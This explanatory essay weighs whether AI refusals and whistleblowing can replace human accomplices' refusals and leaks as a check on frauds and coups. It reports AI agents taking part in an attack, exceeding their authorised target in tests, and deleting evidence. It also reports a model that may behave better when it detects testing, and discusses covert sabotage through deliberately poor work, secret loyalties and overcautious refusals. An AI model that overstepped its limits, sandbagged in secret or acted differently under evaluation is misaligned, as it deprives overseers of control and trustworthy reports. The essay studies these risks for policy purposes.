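These counts are uncertain because METR had to rely on AI agents to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. The searching agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and made errors that the investigators did not always notice at first. Because about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of a different model, which OpenAI never released, their silence is much weaker evidence about AI in general than the silence of 1,200 different people would be about people. No human organiser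 asked the agents to take part, so the incident shows how agents respond to each other rather than to a fraudster.

OpenAI has since reported better behaviour from a newer model. Informed by the incident, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra often recognises when it is being tested, so it may behave better in tests than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, therefore put little weight on its own tests of the model.

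### Refusing without saying so

Some refusals are covert. Some of the policemen at Józefów loitered by the trucks or deliberately missed when they shot, and an AI system could likewise do its job badly on purpose, which might be hard to notice. METR found no case where the agents searching its transcripts had lied about what they found, but it was not confident that it would have detected one.

An AI model that secretly does poor work could disrupt a fraud more than one that openly refuses, because an organiser who thinks the model is trying has no reason to replace it. But hidden refusal of this kind doesn't alert victims, regulators or colleagues, and honest users can't correct a mistaken objection they don't know about. A model that did this whenever it had doubts would also be harder to trust with legitimate tasks, such as auditing accounts.

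### Should an AI system report as well as refuse?

The history of human fraud is a good argument for reporting. Madoff's programmers refused to go on but told nobody outside the firm, and the fraud continued for two more years. An AI system that processes a company's invoices and messages may also see evidence that no single employee has. It has no salary or pension to lose, although its developer might lose customers.

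*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. One of its examples is the software that asks website visitors for consent to collect their data. Earlier studies found that some sites collected data without consent, and an AI agent inside the system could notice this when visitors could not.

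They also acknowledge serious problems. An agent may make false reports, or someone may manipulate it into making them. Attackers could use a reporting channel to extract confidential information. It is unclear who would be liable for a wrongful accusation, or whether laws that protect human whistleblowers would protect an engineer who built a system to report automatically.

False accusations could easily outnumber correct ones, because most office work is honest. As an invented example, suppose an AI system handles a million tasks, 100 of which help a fraud. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly reports one in every 1,000 honest tasks, it will make about 1,000 false reports. If it waits for stronger evidence and wrongly reports only one in every 100,000 honest tasks, it will make about ten false reports, but it might catch only 50 of the fraudulent tasks, 40 fewer than before.

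An AI system often has too little context to meet that higher standard. In the invented gravel scheme, a system that enters invoices might find no record of any deliveries. A human clerk could look for the gravel in the yard or ask the foreman, but the system may have only the files. Those could be incomplete, and a rival or an angry employee could plant forged messages to provoke a report.

A mistaken report also does more harm than a mistaken refusal. If the system wrongly refuses to enter an invoice, somebody else has to enter it, but a manager wrongly reported to the police for stealing may face an investigation or lose their job. It therefore makes sense to require much stronger evidence for an accusation than for a refusal.

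Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules to limit these risks. An agent could use only authorised channels, and someone would check that its claim was coherent and did not conflict with reliable evidence. Reports would normally go first to the organisation's compliance staff, and to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases or if the internal route failed. Reporting internally first would let someone with more context correct many mistakes, but it could also warn managers who were committing fraud. The proposal covers wrongdoing by the organisation behind the system. It treats what an agent learns about its user as a separate question of confidentiality, which leaves open what an AI system should do when the fraudster is a customer.

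How certain an AI system needs to be also depends on what it asks the recipient to do. When GPT-5.2 warned staff that a colleague might be injured and asked them to call the emergency services, a false alarm would have wasted some people's time but accused nobody. Asking an auditor to check whether a delivery arrived is similar, and the auditor can find out more. The case for letting AI systems make such requests is much stronger than for letting them contact the police or the press on their own judgement.

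## How much protection would AI refusals add?

AI systems that refuse to help with serious wrongdoing could make up for much of the protection lost when schemes need fewer people, but only if organisers can't find another system that will do the work. Refusals would do less to replace leaks, because usually only the person who made the request sees the refusal.

### Schemes without accomplices

In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that any ruler depends on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. AI that outperforms human experts, combined with capable robots, could do all of this work. If its owners made it loyal to one person, that person could stage a coup with almost no human supporters and later replace the few who had helped. Strikes would also be much less effective. Wolfgang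 Kapp's 1920 coup might have survived the general strike against it if machines had run Berlin's waterworks.

Fraud requires much less of AI than a coup does. Madoff's accomplices mostly did office work that AI agents can increasingly do. Fisher (2025) writes in *Liberty by Design* that companies, like governments, often avoid illegal acts because employees might refuse or alert the public, and that full automation would remove both restraints.

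The historical record supports this argument better for coups than for other schemes. Fisher's claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, is too strong. At least 80% of the men in Battalion 101 killed civilians, although their commander had offered to excuse some of them. Soldiers may be more reluctant to shoot their compatriots. In corporate fraud, accomplices expose perhaps 1–2% of schemes, so replacing them with AI would prevent few disclosures. It might do more harm by removing the organisers' fear of betrayal.

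MacAskill and Davidson argue that a well-chosen AI character (the stable dispositions that guide a system's behavior) could restore the check. They compare AI developers to people choosing whom to hire for the whole future workforce. They cite the Soviet commanders who refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite alert of incoming American missiles in 1983, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on.

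Both examples are successes in which nobody had time to find a replacement. In Moscow, the crowds and the reluctance of other officers also helped. MacAskill and Davidson think a report from Petrov would very likely have led to full retaliation, but his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Nobody was asking Petrov to do wrong, so his case mainly supports giving AI good judgement. Individual refusals would look much less powerful if the list also included Madoff's programmers and the policemen who asked for guard duty at Józefów.

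AI could change this pattern, though, because copies of one system can fill many posts. The refusals at Józefów failed because most of the 500 men did not refuse. If copies of one AI system had held all 500 posts, that system's character would have determined whether the whole battalion refused.

### Using the law as the standard

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in high-stakes work, such as government, should serve their principals only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It would obey the law only to keep its principal out of trouble, and would break it whenever it expected the principal to gain more than they lost.

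Human officials also have to worry about their own liability. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the law does not treat the system as a person, the medical staff acted in good faith, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from certain government roles unless they demonstrably follow the law.

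A law-following AI system should have refused to write Madoff's false trading records or make HealthSouth's false entries. Seizures of power are harder to judge, because people often dispute the law at the time. South Korea's president had a constitutional power to declare martial law, and the courts took months to rule on how he had used it. An AI system asked to fly troops to parliament on the night of the declaration would have had to decide within minutes. An order to drag lawmakers out of the chamber would have been easier to judge.

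The law also has gaps. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI system to build a new regiment loyal only to him and capable of breaking the law. A system that follows the law but has no rule against creating others that don't might comply. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a warning that AI told to make the "maximum profit legally" would find loopholes that people might never notice. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. Rulers can also change the law, as Italy's parliament did when it decriminalised some false accounting after the Clean Hands investigation.

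### How an AI system differs from a bookkeeper

An organiser who needs a new bookkeeper has to find one, win them over and hope that they don't report the approach. Replacing an AI model that refuses may take minutes. The organiser can try another company's model, or download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can't take back a model that has been downloaded. False ledgers don't require the most capable AI, so an older model may be good enough. Plotters who depend on an army's own AI systems would have fewer options, especially if they had only a few hours.

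A fraud organiser who asks enough accountants will probably find a willing one, because people vary. Asking more copies of an AI model that reliably refuses would not help, because they would all refuse. But this uniformity is dangerous when a refusal fails, because a pretext that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

An AI system has no pay to lose, so it doesn't face the pressures that kept Betty Vinson at WorldCom. But it also can't be sent to prison, so prosecutors have nothing to offer it in return for a confession. An organiser who replaces 17 accomplices with AI therefore has 17 fewer people who might trade evidence for leniency.

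Like Equity Funding's managers, an organiser can divide work to hide its purpose. AI makes this easier because a system may begin each conversation with no memory of the last, whereas colleagues talk to each other. An organiser could ask for a record-keeping program in one conversation and for realistic customer data, supposedly to test it, in another. Forethought recommends that developers log activity and review it later for suspicious patterns, considering each user's job, because some misuse shows up only across many sessions.

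A log of every instruction to an AI system could be even better evidence than Odebrecht's payment records or Montesinos's videotapes. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can delete the logs. And logs expose a fraud late if nobody reads them until the money runs out.

Whether an AI refusal alerts someone who might stop the fraud depends on who made the request. An organiser would just try something else. But in the invented gravel scheme, the cashier pays false invoices without suspecting anything. If an AI system refused to process one and told him why, he would learn of the fraud and could refuse to pay or report it. An AI system that explains its refusals to ordinary employees could therefore turn some of them into informants. An organiser could prevent this by letting only trusted accomplices use the system.

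### A scheme that once needed 20 people

Suppose a fraud once needed 20 particular people but now needs three people and an AI system. All of the following inputs are assumptions:

- Each person refuses with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and has no substitute.
- Each AI model refuses with a probability of 90%, however often the organisers ask.
- Each person who joins has a 2% chance per year of leaking to someone who acts, while the AI never reports anything.

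The scheme proceeds when all three people agree and at least one available model complies. All three people agree 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With five independent models, at least one complies 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so the scheme proceeds 30% of the time (0.73 × 0.41).

| What the scheme needs | Chance that it proceeds | Chance that it proceeds and nobody leaks for five years |
|---|---|---|
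| 20 people and no AI | 12% | 2% |
| Three people and an AI model that never refuses | 73% | 54% |
| Three people and the only available model | 7% | 5% |
| Three people and any of five models that refuse independently | 30% | 22% |
| Three people and any of five models that refuse together | 7% | 5% |

When only one model is available, its refusals more than make up for the lost human refusals but don't fully make up for the lost leaks, since a secret fraud is still about three times as likely as when it needed 20 people. With five independent models, the organisers are better off than before on both measures.

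Changing one assumption at a time in the case with five independent models shows which matters most:

| Change | Chance that the scheme proceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Each person refuses 20% of the time | 21% |
| Ten models are available | 47% |
| Each model refuses 99% of the time | 4% |
| All five models refuse together | 7% |
| One of the five never refuses | 73% |

The protection depends mostly on whether any suitable model will comply. If one of the five always does, refusals by the other four add nothing. This is a realistic worry, since seven of the 16 models in Rivasseau's test deleted evidence every time, and an organiser free to choose among the 16 could easily have found a willing one. Making every available model refuse more reliably would also help a great deal, while doubling the human refusal rate would help less.

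The 12% for the old scheme may overstate the protection from human refusals, because it assumes that nobody who refused could be replaced. With 25 suitable candidates for the 20 posts, the figure would be 97%. Human refusals would then provide almost no protection, so almost none would be lost by needing fewer people, and any AI refusals would be a gain.

Correlation has the opposite effect when a scheme must get past several AI systems. Suppose a false payment has to pass a company's accounting system, its bank's monitoring system and its auditor's system, each of which refuses 90% of the time. If they refuse independently, all three let the payment through only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always agree, they let it through 10% of the time. This helps explain why Forethought wants armies to use AI from several developers, so that one secretly disloyal model can't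 control everything. Using several suppliers can be riskier, though, when plotters need only one of the systems.

### Customers who prefer obedience

Competition could weaken AI refusals. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that customers may prefer obedient models, and that determined users can often get around a model's character by splitting up tasks or retraining the model. But they argue that competition still leaves developers some freedom. Leading companies already sell models with noticeably different characters, and there may be only a few such companies when AI becomes much more powerful. Markets also put little pressure on how a model behaves in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, because hardly any customers choose a model on that basis.

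This reply is more convincing for coups than for fraud. Most customers may not care whether a model would falsify accounts, but a fraudster does, and needs only one company to supply a model that would. MacAskill and Davidson also suggest that people who get used to AI with ethical limits may be horrified by a company that removes them, while people who come to see AI as a mere tool may accept almost any legal use. Developers' early decisions could therefore have lasting effects.

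Refusals also obstruct lawful work. Finding a flaw in a computer system is the first step in both repairing and attacking it, and lobbying can be part of a power grab or of ordinary politics. Forethought warns that overcautious rules reduce productivity, which makes the rules easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Its suggestions include allowing ambiguous tasks but logging and reviewing them, and requiring approval from several people. Both would let more honest work continue, but their effectiveness depends on who reviews or approves the tasks. Diana Henze's complaint to HealthSouth's compliance department, for example, did not stop the fraud there.

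### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government, as a customer, has already penalised an AI company for a refusal. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military under contracts that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

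A federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September, and the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels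 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

In this case a company refused contract terms, rather than a model refusing a task, and the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, so it isn't an example of an accomplice resisting a crime. Both sides can reasonably defend their positions: the Pentagon that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide how an army uses its tools, and Anthropic that a supplier should be free to turn down work without being treated as a security risk.

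The dispute is more useful as evidence of how easily a refusing model can be replaced. Anthropic refused openly, and the matter reached the press and the courts, but the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude and could look for other suppliers. The refusals in Seoul mattered because the president had less than three hours. If other developers conclude from the penalty that keeping limits will lose them government contracts, they may all weaken those limits, and organisers would then have more compliant models to choose from.

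MacAskill and Davidson describe a more extreme version of this problem, in which an AI system sabotages a military operation it considers unjust and the government replaces it with a competitor's obedient model. They would prefer the system to follow clear rules, written with the help of both main political parties, about when it will assist the military. Agreeing on these limits in advance would make a refusal less surprising and perhaps harder to punish.

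### Who decides what AI refuses?

Companies that decide what their models refuse also gain power over everyone who depends on those models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. According to the blog Open Thinkering, this behaviour includes refusing to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators.

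But Anthropic wrote the document and trains the models on it, so it could change both. An article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, objects to calling such a text a constitution, because a real constitution limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled and Anthropic's does not set out to do this. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies, who could train a model to refuse everyone except themselves, to be among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

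Using the law as the standard partly answers this objection, because companies don't write the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this makes the law a more legitimate standard than a developer's own values. Someone still has to check that a model follows its stated standard. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to a model's internal workings and training data to look for secret loyalties. Such an audit protects the public only if the auditors can publish their findings or take them to a regulator.

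### Measures that fit the record

The worked example suggests that an agreement among all major developers would add more protection than one very scrupulous model. They could train their models to refuse the same short list of acts, such as falsifying audited accounts or using force to stop a legislature from voting. If the law required these refusals, none of them would lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. Shared refusals would help most against schemes that need a leading model or must be carried out quickly, and least against a patient fraudster with an open-weight model.

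An AI system that refuses also needs a way to reach someone the organisers don't control. If it finds signs of false accounts, for instance, it could ask the company's outside auditor to check them. For large groups of autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve an order and perhaps allowing a court to veto it.

Slowing down replacements would also help. Refusals have worked best when organisers had only hours or days, so armies could require weeks of independent testing before anyone replaced the AI that controls their weapons. The delay would usually be tolerable for an honest government but probably not for plotters. The rule would need an exception for faulty systems, such as letting armies switch them off and use people instead.

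The few people a scheme still needs become much more important. In the worked example, the chance that at least one accomplice leaks within five years falls from 87% with 20 people to 26% with three. To bring that chance back to 87%, each of the three would need a leak rate of about 13% a year rather than 2%. Leniency, rewards and protection against dismissal could raise the rate, and people may also speak more readily when they know few others can. But organisers who need only three accomplices can choose the three they trust most, so better incentives might not raise the rate enough.

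Even widespread AI refusal may not stop a coup if the systems that refuse merely stand aside. Davidson told AXRP that plotters could succeed with 10% of an army's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. General von Seeckt helped Kapp in the same way in 1920 by refusing to defend the government. But AI systems that fight to protect a government could also fight for a president who has broken the law. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens and leaving the human army to deal with any human insurrection. Plotters would still need to persuade soldiers, some of whom might refuse.
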